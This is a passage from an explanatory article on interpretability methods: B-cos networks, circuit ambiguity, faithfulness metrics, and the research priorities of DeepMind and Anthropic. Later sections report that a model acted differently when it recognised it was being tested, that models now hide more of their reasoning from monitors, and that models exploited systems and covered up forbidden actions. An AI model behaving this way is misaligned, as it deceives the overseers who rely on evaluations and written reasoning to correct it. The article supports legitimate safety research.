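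Including the unusual passages raised the altered GPT-2 XL's average loss to 130, because the model assigned extremely high probability to wrong tokens in a few of them.

The change made one method of estimating attention heads' direct effects exact. The method holds the final divisor fixed. In the original GPT-2 Small, its estimates were off by an average of 49 per cent of the true effect. In the altered model the error was zero, because the divisor is constant.

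Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate, although the method's inventor had called normalisation "a particularly thorny nonlinearity". Baroni and colleagues compared the method's estimates with measured effects on 480 name-completion prompts and found similar errors with and without LayerNorm. Most of the error must therefore come from attention and the MLP layers, at least for the residual stream in GPT-2 Small.

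The altered models also differ from the originals. Their entropy neurons no longer do anything, and the models are overconfident. In ordinary GPT-2 Medium, the stream vector at the first token is nearly ten times as long as those at other tokens, but this difference disappears without LayerNorm. A trace through an altered model may therefore be wrong for the original. Training was unstable and needed considerable tuning for the larger models, and the researchers have not yet tried the method on newer models.

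### B-cos networks: one matrix for each input

Freezing the nonlinear steps of an ordinary network gives an exact matrix for one input, but the matrix may be hard to interpret. B-cos networks, which researchers first developed for images, use training to make these matrices more meaningful. Each unit computes

output = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

where w has length 1 and cos(x, w) measures how closely the input's direction matches w. If B is 1, the unit is linear. If B is larger, the unit responds strongly only to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as w, so training pushes the weights to resemble useful patterns in the input. The units have no biases, which means that the whole output comes from the input.

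For example, let w = (1, 0), x = (3, 4) and B = 2. The dot product is 3 and the cosine is 3/5, so the output is 3 × 3/5 = 1.8. For this input, the unit acts like a linear unit with the row of weights (0.6, 0). The rows in each layer form a matrix, and multiplying the layers' matrices together gives one matrix for the whole network. As *B-cos GNNs* (2026) points out, ReLU networks also have such a matrix for each input, but nothing in their design makes its entries reflect how well weights and inputs match.

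As in the frozen version of the small network, a value's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. In the example, the 4 contributes 0, but replacing it with 0 makes x point in the same direction as w, which raises the output from 1.8 to 3.

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, converted BERT and two similar language models to this design while training them to classify text. To test the explanations, they hid the most important words and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell. A larger fall suggests that the explanation had found words the model relied on:

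| Task | Best other method, ordinary BERT | Best other method, B-cos BERT | B-cos matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 52.2 | 58.0 | 64.2 |
| Film reviews | 58.3 | 70.1 | 75.3 |
| Hate speech | 44.9 | 44.9 | 59.7 |

The middle column gives the fairer comparison, because B-cos models rely on fewer words and their confidence may fall further for that reason alone. The B-cos matrix still did best on all three tasks. It was also at least nine times faster to compute than the other methods, and five people rated its explanations easier to understand.

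Accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point on two tasks and by 4.2 points on film reviews. The design can also strengthen biases. In the hate speech data, 49 per cent of test examples containing the word "black" were labelled positive. Ordinary BERT classified 53 per cent of the examples containing the word as positive, B-cos BERT 57 per cent, and a version with a higher B 74 per cent.

These experiments covered only classifiers that read a whole text at once, not models that write text. The explanations also link input words to the answer without showing the steps in between. *FaCT* (2025) partly addresses this second limitation in image classifiers by combining B-cos layers with sparse autoencoders, which lets researchers trace the contributions of intermediate concepts exactly.

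### Would developers pay for this?

A common objection is that leading developers will not accept worse or more expensive models just to make them easier to trace. The inventors of weight-sparse models agree. In a post also called *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao wrote that the method is unlikely ever to be used directly to train frontier models. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he called the need for special training a downside that his team accepts because the training makes the circuits so clean. Commenting on Gao's announcement, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

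The objection is weaker for bilinear layers, which perform almost as well as standard layers given the same training time. But they solve only part of the problem, and a developer might need several of these changes together. The experiments here mostly tested one change at a time, so the combined effect on performance is unknown. There is also less to gain from redesigning the network if ordinary neurons are as readable as Arora and colleagues suggest.

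Gao and colleagues reply that researchers can learn from small traceable models what to look for in large ones. They would like to build a series of sparse models, up to one as capable as GPT-3, or train sparse models to match a large model on one important behaviour, such as deception. The bracket experiment supports this idea, since a weakness found in a sparse model also appeared in dense ones. Sparse and dense models also tend to predict the same tokens poorly. Neither result proves that they use the same mechanisms, because different mechanisms can fail on the same inputs.

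Small models are already useful for testing other methods. Korznikov and colleagues knew exactly which vectors their model's neurons write, so they could check how well other tools recovered them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, transcoders averaged 0.71 and sparse autoencoders 0.47. The test somewhat favours transcoders, because they have the same structure as the sparse MLP layer they imitate.

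## Whether a trace is unique, checkable and worth its cost

Researchers rarely know in advance how a trained network does a task. They usually accept a circuit if it reproduces the network's behaviour, but several different circuits may pass that test. The following network shows how. It computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1:

d = max(0, a − b)
e = max(0, b − a)
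f = max(0, a + b)
g = max(0, a + b − 1)
y = d + e + f − 2g

The network's answer is 1 if y is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

| a, b | d | e | f | g | y | d + e only | f − 2g only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons d and e together get every answer right without f and g, and f and g together do so without d and e. Neurons d and e check whether one input is larger than the other, while f and g add the inputs and cancel the total when both are 1. Of the 16 ways to choose which of the four neurons to keep and which to zero, six give perfect accuracy.

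Stricter tests remove some of this ambiguity. When the answer is 1, each pair gives only half the full value of y, so a faithfulness score based on the size of y would be 0.5. Each pair also fails circuit completeness, because the other pair still computes XOR after the first is ablated. The most accurate description is that the network computes XOR twice and adds the results.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

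*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the possible explanations of trained networks. Its main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation had to specify which parts of the network perform the computation and which logic gates, such as AND and OR, those parts implement.

The researchers ran every possible circuit as if it were a separate network and found 85 with perfect accuracy. For each one, they looked for cut-offs that would turn the neurons' activations into the zeros and ones of a logic gate. A neuron can have more than one such cut-off. In the example above, f takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so a cut-off between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate and a cut-off between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. The later neurons ruled out some of these choices, but the 85 circuits still had an average of 535.8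 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

They also tried the opposite order, starting with a logical formula and looking for neurons that carry out its intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate step in the formula, made the corresponding change in the network and checked that the outputs still agreed. They tested two of the 56 XOR formulas they had listed and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula. Testing with interventions therefore did not single out one algorithm or one location.

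Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment on networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer, trained on various logic gates. The median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, even though they counted only circuits that left out at least about 30 per cent of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The median number of matches for formulas grew from 8 to 3,700.

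Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Language models perform far more than four tasks, so they may have fewer alternative explanations. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones also had many explanations. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts depend on tests that are easy to pass. The circuit search measured only accuracy, and XOR has only four basic inputs, so a wrong explanation can easily fit. A varied set of sentences would rule out more circuits. Still, Drori's search in a sparse language model found a circuit for a rule the model would not be expected to have learned, so this can happen in more complex models too.

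Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. Researchers could choose the smallest circuit, but several may be equally small, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a circuit that works in a completely different way. They could also require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, leaving out only what they can show has no causal role. Or they could combine several kinds of test, as neuroscientists do.

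Another response is to accept more than one explanation, as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This is reasonable if the explanations agree wherever they will be used, but the two XOR circuits disagree at a = 2 and b = 0. There, d and e give 2, as does the full network, while f and g give 0. Someone who had found only f and g would predict the wrong answer on this new input.

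This ambiguity arises when researchers try to summarise many removal effects as a short account of how the network works. A single removal effect with a given replacement value isn't ambiguous in this way.

### How hard it is to find the best circuit

Checking every circuit is possible only in tiny networks. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so the number of possible sets of neurons has about 138,000 digits.

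Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham investigated whether a cleverer method could avoid this search, in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). They studied how the computing time for different questions about networks made up of MLP layers grows with the size of the network. Many of the questions are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for answering one of them for every network could also be used to solve thousands of difficult problems in logic and scheduling quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

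It is NP-hard to find a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output on a single input. Requiring the circuit to work on every possible input doesn't make the task easier. Many related questions also stay hard if researchers limit features such as the network's depth or accept an approximate answer.

Some more modest questions can be answered quickly. To find neurons that are active on one group of inputs and inactive on another, a researcher only has to run the inputs and record which neurons are active. Adolfi and colleagues also show how to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. The method puts the neurons in a list and removes them in order. The full network produces the behaviour and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more neuron must break it. A researcher can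 find that point by repeatedly halving the part of the list that contains it, which takes about 19 tests for 458,752 neurons.

In the XOR network, this method finds the circuit f and g if it tries removing the neurons in the order d, e, f, g. Reversing the order gives d and e instead. The search is fast because it stops at one of several possible answers, and in a large network that answer may also include many unnecessary neurons.

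NP-hardness describes the worst case, and the hardest networks may differ greatly from trained ones. NP-hardness proofs typically construct a network whose weights encode a difficult puzzle, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network. Airlines and delivery companies regularly find good solutions to large NP-hard scheduling problems because real schedules have structure that a program can exploit. Trained networks may have useful structure too, since gradient-based methods can find a circuit of about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement in Llama. But these methods can't guarantee that the circuit is complete or that no smaller one exists. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, from February 2026, studies how to find circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

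### Why the same circuit gets different scores

Even for a single circuit, the faithfulness score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in the units they ablated, the replacement values, the token positions, and whether they ablated the circuit or everything else.

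Miller and colleagues then retested the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Small, which had originally scored 87 per cent. Ablating connections instead of whole attention heads raised the score. Using values from another sentence instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating at every token instead of only the positions the circuit left out. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent, and others gave negative scores, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name. The version that best matched the circuit's original description, with specific connections at specific tokens, had a median score well above 100 per cent.

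The score also depended on when the averaging was done. Suppose the gap between the two names' logits is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another in the full model, and 3 and 2 on the same prompts in the circuit. Averaging the gaps first gives a score of 100 per cent. Calculating a score for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. The original study averaged the gaps first, which hid large differences between prompts. The middle half of the prompts had scores spread over as much as 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of per cent. Very large scores can occur when the full model's gap is close to zero.

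Miller and colleagues investigated which circuit was "right" using tiny transformers whose weights had been compiled from a known program. One of these transformers calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x". A connection from the input carries the position of each token to an attention head. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Resample ablation replaces it with the value from another input, where the positions are the same, so the circuit can leave the connection out.

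An earlier study tested three automated search methods on this model, and all three seemed to miss part of the correct circuit. But the study had defined that circuit using zero ablation, while the methods used resample ablation or an approximation of it. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit to match the methods' ablation and adapted two of the methods to rank connections. All three then found the circuit perfectly.

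Scores therefore disagree partly because the ablation methods test different things. For the name-completion task, zero ablation tests for everything the model needs, including the information that makes it output a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences keeps that information and tests only how the model chooses between the names. Neither method is wrong, but a score means little unless the researchers say which one they used.

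Later researchers have dealt with this in several ways. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark fixes the replacement prompts and circuit sizes so that scores are comparable, though this doesn't show that its choices are the best ones. Parameter decomposition instead tests the pieces of a model under many different ablations, with limited success so far.

Researchers can also avoid choosing an ablation method by using a circuit to predict something new about the intact model, as Gao and colleagues did with their bracket-counting circuit. But each prediction tests only part of an explanation.

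### DeepMind's turn to practical problems

A correct explanation may still not be worth the effort of finding it. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. The team now works directly on problems it considers important for making advanced AI safe, and measures progress with "proxy tasks", tests on today's models that stand in for those larger goals.

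One influence on their thinking was an Anthropic experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it was unusually good at recognising that it was being tested. Researchers recorded the difference between its activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". When they subtracted this difference during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Nanda pointed out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, that this useful result required almost no understanding of the model's mechanisms.

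The team's own work on sparse autoencoders also contributed. During 2024, the researchers improved how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations, but they wrote in their post that they couldn't tell what a given error rate meant for any practical use. They learned more by trying specific tasks. They had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. According to Nanda, autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour. Simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

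The DeepMind researchers argue that detailed reverse-engineering is still far from its goal, while partial understanding has already helped with safety. They don't say that reverse-engineering is useless or should stop. The Sonnet experiment supports their claim about partial understanding. It is weaker evidence for their claim about reverse-engineering, because a simple method's success on one problem doesn't show that a detailed trace would fail on others.

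A researcher commenting on the post objected that choosing projects by their expected impact can steer people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller, practical steps. The disagreement is partly about how much time there is, since basic research is more worthwhile if safety researchers have decades to use the results.

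### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, described a similar change in priorities on 3 December 2026. For years, the team had mainly aimed to break models down completely into understandable parts and describe how those parts interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models at other levels of abstraction.

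One reason to trace activations is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to monitor it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the important calculation happens only in activations, researchers will need ways to inspect them directly.

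Another reason is that AI systems have already behaved badly outside the laboratory. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic needs to explain such incidents to the public and prevent more of them, so its researchers have to find out what the model was representing when it acted and which parts of the context influenced it.

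These questions are still about how activations affect the output, but an answer has to cover less of the model. An investigator who wants to know why a model attacked a particular server doesn't need a description of every neuron, but a wrong description of the few that mattered could lead to the wrong fix. The two teams' reasons also differ somewhat. DeepMind's researchers were partly responding to disappointing results, while Anthropic's stress how urgently developers need answers.

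### Could AI agents make detailed tracing affordable?

Goodfire's researchers are more optimistic about understanding whole networks. In an essay, Cammarata argues that the field should return to studying a network's own neurons and circuits, with AI agents running experiments to test explanations at scale. The essay reports similar findings in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. During OpenAI's recent talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

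Automation changes the cost of some tasks much more than others. Suppose an agent could describe and test one neuron for a dollar. Covering every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B would cost about $459,000, and researchers could reuse the descriptions for every prompt. But testing each of the roughly 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers at the same price would cost about $100 billion. A circuit of 200 neurons has only 19,900 pairs, which would cost $19,900 to test. At these prices, researchers could afford to have agents study particular behaviours in detail, but they would still need a good way to choose which interactions to test across the whole model.

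Using agents for this research could also produce more wrong explanations, because an agent that tries thousands of circuits may find some that fit by chance. Agents can help catch these errors by testing each explanation on new inputs and looking for cases where rival explanations disagree. Tigges and colleagues took a step in this direction by having their agents write new text to activate the neurons the agents had described. The tests would need to be separate from the search, so that an agent can't keep adjusting its explanation until it passes.

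DeepMind's experience suggests also testing whether a detailed trace does something useful that a simpler method can't. Trained classifiers are usually better than neurons at spotting harmful text, but tracing has looked more useful when researchers didn't know what to search for, as in the experiment on leftover pills.
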